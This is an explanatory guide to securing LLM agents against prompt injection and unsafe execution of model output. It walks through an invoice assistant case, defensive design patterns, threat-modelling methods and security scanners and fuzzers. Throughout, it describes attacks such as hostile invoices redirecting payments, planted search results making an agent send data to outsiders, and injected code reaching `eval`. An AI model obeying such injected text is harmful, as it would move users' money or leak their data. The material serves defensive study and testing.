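The calculation can still help a team decide whether to inspect a document again. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, using Chapman's estimate to make that decision gave better results than never inspecting again. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* cautions that a method that is occasionally far out is hard to trust, because the user cannot tell which estimates are bad. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most software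 studies had evaluated the method and that the field still needed experience of using it.

Nobody appears to have tested the formula on execution surfaces. A team can reasonably treat an estimate above its count as a reason to search again, but it should not treat a matching estimate as evidence that the list is complete. The wholesaler's team searched the model server, browser code and payment library that the backward pass had left out, which would have been sensible whatever the estimate was.

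### A record for each surface

The team recorded six facts about each surface: the source, the interpreter (the program that acts on the output), that program's privileges, any guard, the effect of a harmful output, and whether anyone could reverse the effect. Here are the records for the two surfaces that worried the team most:

| | Chart code | Payment call |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff questions and invoice text, through the model | Account number and amount that the model copies from an invoice |
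| Interpreter | Python on the assistant's server | Payment provider |
| Privileges | Can read every invoice and the stored payment key | Can pay any account, up to €20,000 a day |
| Guard | List of forbidden words | Staff approval of the supplier's name and the amount |
| Effect | Runs almost any program | Sends money |
| Reversible? | Changed files, from backups; leaked data, no | Only if the bank can recover the money |

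Most of these fields come from Cui, who compared three ways of describing the same operations in nine cases. Descriptions that named only the operation preserved 20.0% of the relevant context and none of the five guards present. Descriptions that added some structure and the operation's effect preserved 40.0% of the context, but still no guards. The full record preserved 91.1% and all five guards. The comparison somewhat favours the full record, because it measures how much a description retains and the full record has more fields. It does not show that reviewers make better decisions with the full record.

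Teams will need to fill in the privileges themselves. Cui's analyser recovered no explicit information about privileges from any of the 67 projects, because privileges usually depend on how someone installs the software. The user account that the team noted at the start is therefore part of the evidence for these privileges.

Reversibility is an addition to Cui's fields. It helps a small team decide what to examine first, because a mistake that staff can undo in a minute is less urgent than one that sends money or confidential data to a stranger. The team should also consider what could happen before anyone notices the mistake. For example, backups help with a deleted invoice only if the company still has one from before the deletion.

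### Testing with harmless markers

The records so far describe what the software appears to do, so the team checked them using a copy of the assistant with invented invoices, dummy passwords and no connection to the company's mailbox or bank. For a quick test on Windows, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a temporary environment that discards its contents when it is closed.

Cui confirmed behaviours in a similar way, sometimes replacing the part of a program that would have an outside effect with a harmless substitute. The wholesaler's team replaced the payment provider with a small program that recorded each request and sent no money.

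A marker is a harmless value unusual enough to recognise wherever it turns up. The team first wrote the tool calls by hand and passed them to the parser without using the model, because a model's refusal to write a call would have taught them about that model on that day but nothing about the software behind it. They then ran a smaller number of complete tests that began with an invoice and included the model.

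The marker for the chart code was a short program that created an empty file called `HERON-41` outside the chart folder. The file appeared, so the list of forbidden words did not confine the code to charts. The same program could also open a dummy payment key. For the payment call, the team wrote a test invoice with a familiar supplier's name and an invented account number. A colleague approved the request, which showed the right name and amount but no account number, and the invented number then reached the substitute payment program.

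Simpler markers were enough for some other surfaces. A search for a supplier called O'Neill caused an error, which suggested that the filter mishandled quotation marks. A supplier name written as a sum appeared in the spreadsheet as the total, so the program was calculating it.

A surface may still be unsafe even if the marker does not appear, because another input might get past the guard. The team should write down exactly what it tried and label the result unconfirmed. If a test reveals a flaw in somebody else's framework, the team should report it privately to the maintainers before publishing details.

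### Remove, constrain, isolate or accept

Removing a surface is usually the safest choice if nobody needs it. The team took `download_file` out of the registry and switched off the debug service, and none of the staff noticed. When people need a function, the team can constrain what the model may choose, or isolate the program so that a harmful choice has little effect. If the team accepts a risk, it leaves the surface as it is and should record the reason, the date and the name of someone with the authority to make that decision.

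In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for building the constraints into an agent's structure. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They do not expect general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model to achieve this reliably, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

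| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What a hostile invoice could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | Very little, because the model does not read it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading the invoice | Change a value in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each invoice and gives a restricted answer | Cause a false answer about itself |
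| Dual model | A model without tools reads the invoice, and the model with tools never does | Supply a false value for a tool call |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any software reads the invoice | Change a value that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Much the same as before, because the pattern mainly addresses hostile users |

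Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. In a simple design, instructions in one hostile file could make the agent collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a hostile file can still get that file included, but they can't affect how the agent treats the others. This works only if the model that sends the email does not read the text of the files, because that text may contain the hostile instructions.

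The dual-model pattern is useful when a yes-or-no answer isn't enough. The model that reads the invoice finds the account number, and ordinary software stores it under a label such as `$VAR`. The model with tools can then tell the software to pay `$VAR` without receiving the account number. An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore never reaches the model that can act on it. But if the invoice contains a criminal's account number, the software will still send the money there.

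The code-then-execute pattern adds an execution surface because the software runs a program that the model wrote. That program needs to be written in a restricted language or run in a sandbox, even though the model wrote it before any hostile text arrived.

The evidence for the patterns is mostly argument. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten designs, including a customer service chatbot and a coding agent, and explain what each design would still allow. Readers can check this reasoning, but it doesn't show how well developers implement the patterns in practice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns because no single one is likely to deal with every threat.

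#### The decision on the chart code

The team considered running the chart code in a sandbox with no network access, no payment key and a copy of only the figures it needed. This would have kept the full flexibility of Python and contained most of the possible harm. But 47 of the last 50 requests in the chat logs were for bar or line charts of spending by supplier or month.

The team therefore removed the chart code and used the action selector pattern. The model now chooses a chart type, a grouping and a date range from fixed lists, and ordinary code draws the chart and sends it straight to the user's screen. Staff can no longer request unusual charts, so the three people who had wanted them use the spreadsheet export instead. When the team repeated the marker test, the dispatcher rejected the call because it no longer accepted any parameter that could contain code.

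If half the requests had been unusual, the sandbox would probably have been the better choice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing any agent's actions as far as possible and giving it tools that do less. Their example is `find`, a standard command that locates files but can also run programs on them. An agent that only needs to find files should have a search tool without that ability.

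#### The decision on the payment call

The team could not remove the call because the company wanted to keep scheduled payments. A sandbox would not have prevented the harm, which occurs at the bank, so the team had to constrain the call.

The plan-then-execute pattern would have stopped an invoice from adding a second payment, but the invoice could still have changed the account number in the planned payment. The dual-model pattern had the same weakness. A stricter approval request would have shown staff the account number, but few people would remember whether it was correct, and people often approve requests they should refuse.

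The team decided that the model should supply only an invoice number, not an account number. Ordinary code looks up the supplier's account in a register that staff maintain and the assistant can read but not change. The code refuses the payment if the amount does not match a purchase order or if the company has already paid the invoice. Approval remains as an additional check, and the approval request now shows the account number and the purchase order.

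In the repeated test, the marker account number from the invoice no longer reached the substitute payment program. The model could still schedule a genuine payment earlier than necessary, and a criminal could still persuade a member of staff to change the register. The finance manager accepted early payment because it costs the company little. For changes to the register, the company adopted an office procedure instead of changing the software. Staff must telephone the supplier on a number they already have.

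### Repeating the process

The list describes one version of the assistant with one set of permissions. A new tool, an upgraded package, a different model server or access to another folder can add a surface or weaken a guard. The studies of outdated threat models suggest that a team is unlikely to keep the list current if it has to repeat all the work by hand after every change.

The team can automate some of this work with a short program that compares the tool registry, package versions, permissions and listening services with the saved copies each time the assistant starts. If something differs, the team can repeat the forward and backward passes for the affected part and rerun its saved marker tests. MCP servers need more frequent checks, because another company can change their tools while the assistant is running. The team also needs a calendar reminder to check for changes outside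 the server, because no program on the server will detect, for example, that the accountant has started importing spreadsheets automatically.

The team can also use the records to see which changes matter most. Six weeks after the review, the company that runs the wholesaler's accounting system added a tool called `update_supplier` to its MCP server. The tool can change a supplier's bank account, and the payment call is safe only if the model can't do that. A reviewer who considered the tool alone might have approved it, because it sounds like a tool for correcting addresses. The team blocked it before the assistant could offer it to the model.

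## How much of the search can published methods and tools do?

The wholesaler's team did most of its search by hand. It could have taken questions from published threat modelling methods and used analysis tools to scan much of the code. How much either would have helped depends on what the team already knew to look for.

### Would a method reveal a missing interpreter?

The hotel search in Semantic Kernel is a good test because a team's diagram could easily omit the Python interpreter that evaluates the filter. Nobody appears to have tried the main methods on such a diagram, so the answers here are inferences from what each method requires a team to write down.

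When Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE to OpenClaw, they asked what privileged operation follows after data crosses a trust boundary. A team could find the missing interpreter by asking the same question, but only if someone read the framework's code to answer it. A team that relied on the diagram would answer "searches the hotels" and miss the interpreter.

None of the three main boundaries in Zhang and colleagues' OpenClaw diagram is directly after the model. The flawed parser in vLLM could run code before the agent handed anything to a tool, so a team that examined only those boundaries might miss a similar flaw. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by listing the parser among the components to inspect.

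MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method for AI agents published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes the original version, in which a team divides its system into seven layers: the model, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The team picks relevant threats from a list for each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, rates them all and plans defences.

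MAESTRO gives frameworks their own layer, which helps because the team has to consider what could go wrong inside the framework. The threats for that layer include code injection, but the entry describes attacks through user input, so a developer who thinks of the city name as the model's output might skip the entry. MAESTRO lists tool misuse in the ecosystem layer, defined as manipulating an agent into using a tool in an unintended way, but in the hotel search the model would be using the tool for its intended purpose.

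STRIDE describes a hidden call to `eval` well once the team knows about it, because the call is an ordinary software flaw. Huang criticises STRIDE for leaving out threats such as poisoned training data and unpredictable agent behaviour, but those omissions matter for other purposes. The Cloud Security Alliance has since expanded MAESTRO to ten layers in version 2.0, including layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that cut across the others. These cross-cutting layers may help a company supervise its agents, but none is an obvious place to record that a search runs Python.

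OWASP's two lists come closer to naming the problem. The list for language-model applications includes improper output handling, which means passing on a model's output without adequate checks. The separate list for agents, released on 9 December 2025 according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, includes "unexpected code execution". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this entry as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05* explains that it extends improper output handling to chains of tools.

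But a team can go through a list of risks without taking an inventory. Someone could write "not applicable, the agent doesn't run code" beside the entry for unexpected code execution, and for the hotel finder that would seem correct. The lists may work better as a check on another method. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used one this way when they found that three methods for AI systems had produced no threats under improper output handling.

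MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, says it contains 84. A team that uses ATLAS writes down how an attacker might proceed, which helps it test a tool it already considers dangerous but is less useful for discovering that a component exists. OpenClaw's developers organised their threat model around ATLAS, but their table of data flows omits messages between agents.

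| Method | What the team writes down | Likely result for the hotel search |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A diagram, its trust boundaries and the threats at each | Finds `eval` if someone inspects the framework to see what the search does |
| MAESTRO | The system's parts by layer, with threats within and between layers | Lists the framework, but may consider code injection only for user input |
| OWASP lists | The listed risks that apply | Raises the right question, but the team may answer it from the incomplete diagram |
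| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques an attacker might use | Considers code execution, but mainly for tools the team already distrusts |

Which method a team uses probably matters less than whether somebody reads the framework's code while using it. Many teams may not use a method at all. Leath and Huang write that the security teams they talk to have agents in production but no threat models for them, and they don't think a lack of knowledge is the reason.

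### Recall and precision

Tools can do some of that reading. Researchers usually judge them by recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real flaws. If a program has 10 flaws and a tool reports 20 findings, 8 of which are real, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose a tool catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of harmless passages. On a benchmark with 100 flaws and 100 harmless passages, it reports 90 flaws and raises 5 false alarms, so its precision is 95%. In a large program with 100 flaws and 9,900 harmless passages, it still reports 90 flaws but raises 495 false alarms, so its precision falls to 15%. High precision on a small benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much work the tool will create on a real project.

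### ClawAudit's results on OpenClaw

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit, which adds checks for agents to two existing static analysers. It has 47 rules for Semgrep, which compares code with patterns, and 30 queries for CodeQL, which turns a program into a database that an analyst can query.

Many of the rules look for a risky operation in a function that contains no recognised guard. One looks for code that builds a file path from a variable with a name such as `filename` or `userpath`, and reports it if the same function contains no call that could keep the path inside a permitted folder.

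The researchers wrote the rules using 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 2026. They then tested the finished rules once on 217 later advisories, running the analysers on the affected files as they were before each fix.

| Analyser | Flaws found with standard rules | Flaws found with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

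About 2,815 standard Semgrep rules and 104 standard CodeQL queries together found only 31.3% of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues argue that the standard rules cover mistakes typical of web applications, while agents load skills, save memories and build prompts. If so, adding more general-purpose rules would not help much.

Recall was similar for the earlier and later advisories, so the rules did not match only the old flaws. Command injection, one of the types most relevant to execution surfaces, was an exception. ClawAudit's recall with CodeQL fell from 90% on the 20 earlier cases to 60% on the 10 later ones, because two of the queries described the dangerous code too narrowly. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate well, but the drop is a reason not to rely on the overall recall figure for command injection.

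The recall figures are also generous. The researchers counted a flaw as found if the tool reported anything in any file that the developers later changed to fix it, even if the report concerned something else. They didn't run the same test on comparable files without flaws, so it is unclear how many of these matches were coincidences.

ClawAudit was much less convincing on OpenClaw's current code. Across 16,433 files, it produced 3,473 findings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. A reviewer checked 25 from each set and judged three in each to be real, a precision of 12%. A finding counted as real if the code matched the problem the rule describes, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

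The researchers checked only 50 findings, so the margin of error runs from roughly 6% to 24%. The true figure may well be towards the low end or below it, because they spread the sample across the rules, and the rules that produced the most findings yielded no real ones. At ten minutes a finding, one person would need about 72 working days to check the Semgrep results alone.

A team with less time could start with the narrower rules, which produced all six real findings. One of these rules flags a sandbox that is off by default, and another flags an access check that lets callers in by default. A broad rule much like the file-path example produced no real findings.

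Incomplete blocklists are especially hard for this kind of tool to detect. ClawAudit's rules found 6 of 16 such flaws with Semgrep and 8 with CodeQL, because a list that lacks a dangerous name looks just like a complete one. A scanner could easily have flagged the call to `eval` behind the hotel search, but it probably couldn't have detected that the validator in front of it was inadequate.

A scan can also report no vulnerabilities of a given type because the query for them did not finish. On OpenClaw's code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including the one for command injection, each failed to finish within four hours. A team that sees no command injection in its results should check that the query finished.

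### Other ways to trace values through code

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agents written in Python. It treats functions that developers have labelled as tools as riskier than ordinary functions, because the model may supply their arguments. It also reads deployment files and can find MCP servers with access to too many folders. A separate command connects to a running MCP server and examines its list of tools without calling them, which would help a team compare the registry with the design.

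Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in a benchmark and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found 10. Agent Audit's developers built the benchmark, from only 22 samples. Ten of the flaws concern MCP settings and 12 concern exposed passwords or keys, so more than half of the test has little to do with finding where model output is executed.

Agent Audit follows a value only within one function. If a search tool passes a city name to a helper function that calls `eval` on it, the scanner can miss that the value came from the tool. It may still flag the `eval` call, but a reviewer would have to work out that model output can reach it.

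AgentSecGraph, the analyser that Cui used to count sensitive operations in 67 projects, starts at each operation and traces its values backwards. The trace stops if the program has replaced a value with a fixed one. AgentSecGraph recognises the ways that several frameworks, including LangChain and Semantic Kernel, mark functions as tools, but it found such markings for only 749 operations, about 3% of the total. Some of the rest probably have nothing to do with tools, while others may be reached through code that the analyser doesn't recognise. Cui also describes TaintP2X, which traces model-generated values forwards, towards sensitive operations.

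### Tools that run the agent

A fuzzer runs software with many different inputs and watches what happens. According to Cui, AgentFuzz searches for prompts that trigger sensitive operations in an agent. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to flaws that take several tools to trigger. For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a bug, and the agent might search for a patch, download it, save it and run it. Each call is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's machine.

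ChainFuzzer first reads the code to find tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation. It then works backwards to the tools that could supply those inputs, directly or through a saved file or database record. Next it writes a prompt meant to make the agent call this chain of tools in order. If the agent does something else, ChainFuzzer uses the log to revise the prompt and tries again. Once the agent follows the chain reliably, ChainFuzzer tests whether a harmful input has an observable effect.

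Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 flaws in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. Only one application had none. Because 302 of the flaws required more than one tool, reviewing each tool by itself would probably have missed many of them. However, the researchers also count attacks by a malicious user of a remote agent, and some of those would matter much less if the user ran the agent on their own laptop.

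Revising the prompts raised the share of chains that the agents would follow from 27% to 95%. The models also refused or altered some of the harmful test inputs. When ChainFuzzer varied the inputs, the share that triggered a flaw rose from 18% to 89%. Because the model can interfere with tests in this way, there is good reason to test tools without it first, as the wholesaler's team did.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines both techniques to examine MCP servers. It uses CodeQL to trace a parameter to a sensitive operation and identify which of the server's tools contains the flaw. An agent then calls that tool on a copy of the server modified to record whether the input reaches that operation. VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw only if it can observe the effect.

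The researchers scanned 39,884 server projects and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time they wrote the paper. That is fewer than three flaws per thousand projects, but the other servers aren't necessarily safe, because VIPER-MCP looks for only three types of flaw: command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (making a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses).

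In a separate test, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 servers that experts had judged free of such flaws. But it had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers itself. If it found all of those again, as seems likely, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Sun and colleagues say it missed the remaining ten because their flaws were of types it doesn't cover, such as SQL injection and code injection (the type of flaw in the hotel search).

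### Auditing recorded runs

None of these tools can easily show that a web page influenced a tool call if the call contains none of the page's words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) addresses this with NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a completed run. In one of the paper's examples, a planted search result makes an agent send its research to an outside address instead of running code as usual. The planted text changes which tool the agent uses but may not appear in what the agent sends.

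For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first looks for text that matches or resembles content from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it replaces the source's content with something neutral and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call. It also stores a record of the source with each saved memory, so it can connect a memory from one session to an action in another.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, and in half of them a source really influences a sensitive call. NeuroTaint's recall was 93.5% and its precision was 92.1%. On a measure that combines the two, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES, an earlier system that mainly follows labels along known paths between tools, scored 0.522. The researchers designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was meant to detect, so NeuroTaint may do less well elsewhere. The model's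 answer is also a prediction about what the agent would have done, and the agent might behave differently if run again.

A team could use NeuroTaint to investigate an incident or find unexpected connections between tools, but the team has to declare which tools are sources and which are sinks. In the hotel search, the log would show the call to `search_hotels` but not the `eval` that ran inside it. NeuroTaint would check the search only if the team had already declared it a sink.

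### Limits that the tools share

Nearly all these tools start from a list of sensitive operations. VIPER-MCP lists 367 functions for running commands, opening files and making network requests, but a longer list would not solve the problem of output that another program interprets. The wholesaler's agent only wrote a spreadsheet file, and the spreadsheet program on the accountant's computer interpreted the formula. A scanner could flag the code that wrote the file, but nothing in the agent's code would show that a spreadsheet program would interpret its contents.

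Static analysers may also miss tools that a framework registers only at runtime, so a team still needs to export the registry from the running agent. If another company runs an MCP server, the team usually can't scan its code. It can read the tools' descriptions, but these are a poor substitute. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* examined 1,856 tools and found that only 7% had descriptions with security restrictions or warnings. Sun and colleagues also tested a Cisco scanner that relies on descriptions and settings. It missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the 130 harmless ones, often because a legitimate tool sounded powerful.

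Static analysis also can't trace text through the model. ClawAudit and VIPER-MCP avoid the problem by treating certain inputs as untrusted wherever they came from. This can find a missing guard inside a tool, but it can't show which emails or web pages could influence the tool call.

For the invoice assistant, static analysis could probably have done much of the backward search, as long as the team scanned the framework as well as its own code. People would still have had to check the findings and follow the output to the browser, the payment provider and the accountant.

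### From finding a flaw to fixing it

After the search, the team still has to repair the flaws it found. Ma and colleagues tested whether AI can do this, using all 20 combinations of five repair agents and four models. Each attempt started with a description of the flaw, so the agent didn't have to find it. A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, resisted several versions of the attack and passed tests of normal use.

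The success rate averaged about a quarter but varied widely between models. With the repair agent OpenHands, GPT-4o fixed 3 of the 41 flaws that require a model, while the newer GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 22. Models have improved considerably since then, so current success rates are probably higher. Knowing how the repairs failed is likely to remain useful for longer than the rates themselves.

Of the 571 failed attempts, only 88 (15%) changed the wrong part of the code. In 219 (38%), the program still worked normally but at least one version of the attack succeeded. In 120 (21%), the patch stopped the attacks but broke something that legitimate users needed.

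Success also depended on the type of flaw. The best combination fixed 15 of 20 flaws involving generated code, but no combination fixed more than two of the seven involving database queries or two of the seven involving tool calls. Ma and colleagues suggest that a call to `eval` gives the repair agent an obvious place to make the fix. For a database flaw, the agent has to decide which queries to allow. The groups are small, but this explanation fits the failed LlamaIndex repair, which blocked harmless queries containing the word "attach".

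People write incomplete fixes too. Attackers could make a web page conversion tool in mcp-markdownify-server request pages from the server's private network. A developer restricted the tool to public web addresses, but a user later pointed out that attackers could get around the check.

The paper that describes that case also proposes SpellSmith, which adds security guidance to a tool's description and has the model review each call before making it, without changing the tool's code. In the paper's tests, 0.13% of attacks succeeded, or about one of 792 malicious prompts. This could be useful while a team waits for a proper fix, but the flaw remains in the tool, and anyone who can call the tool without going through the model avoids the protection.

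A team can reduce the risk of a partial fix, whoever writes it, by preparing tests for both attacks and normal use before anyone changes the code. For the hotel search, one test would check that searching for L'Aquila returns hotels. Others would put several kinds of harmless Python expression in the city field and check that none runs.
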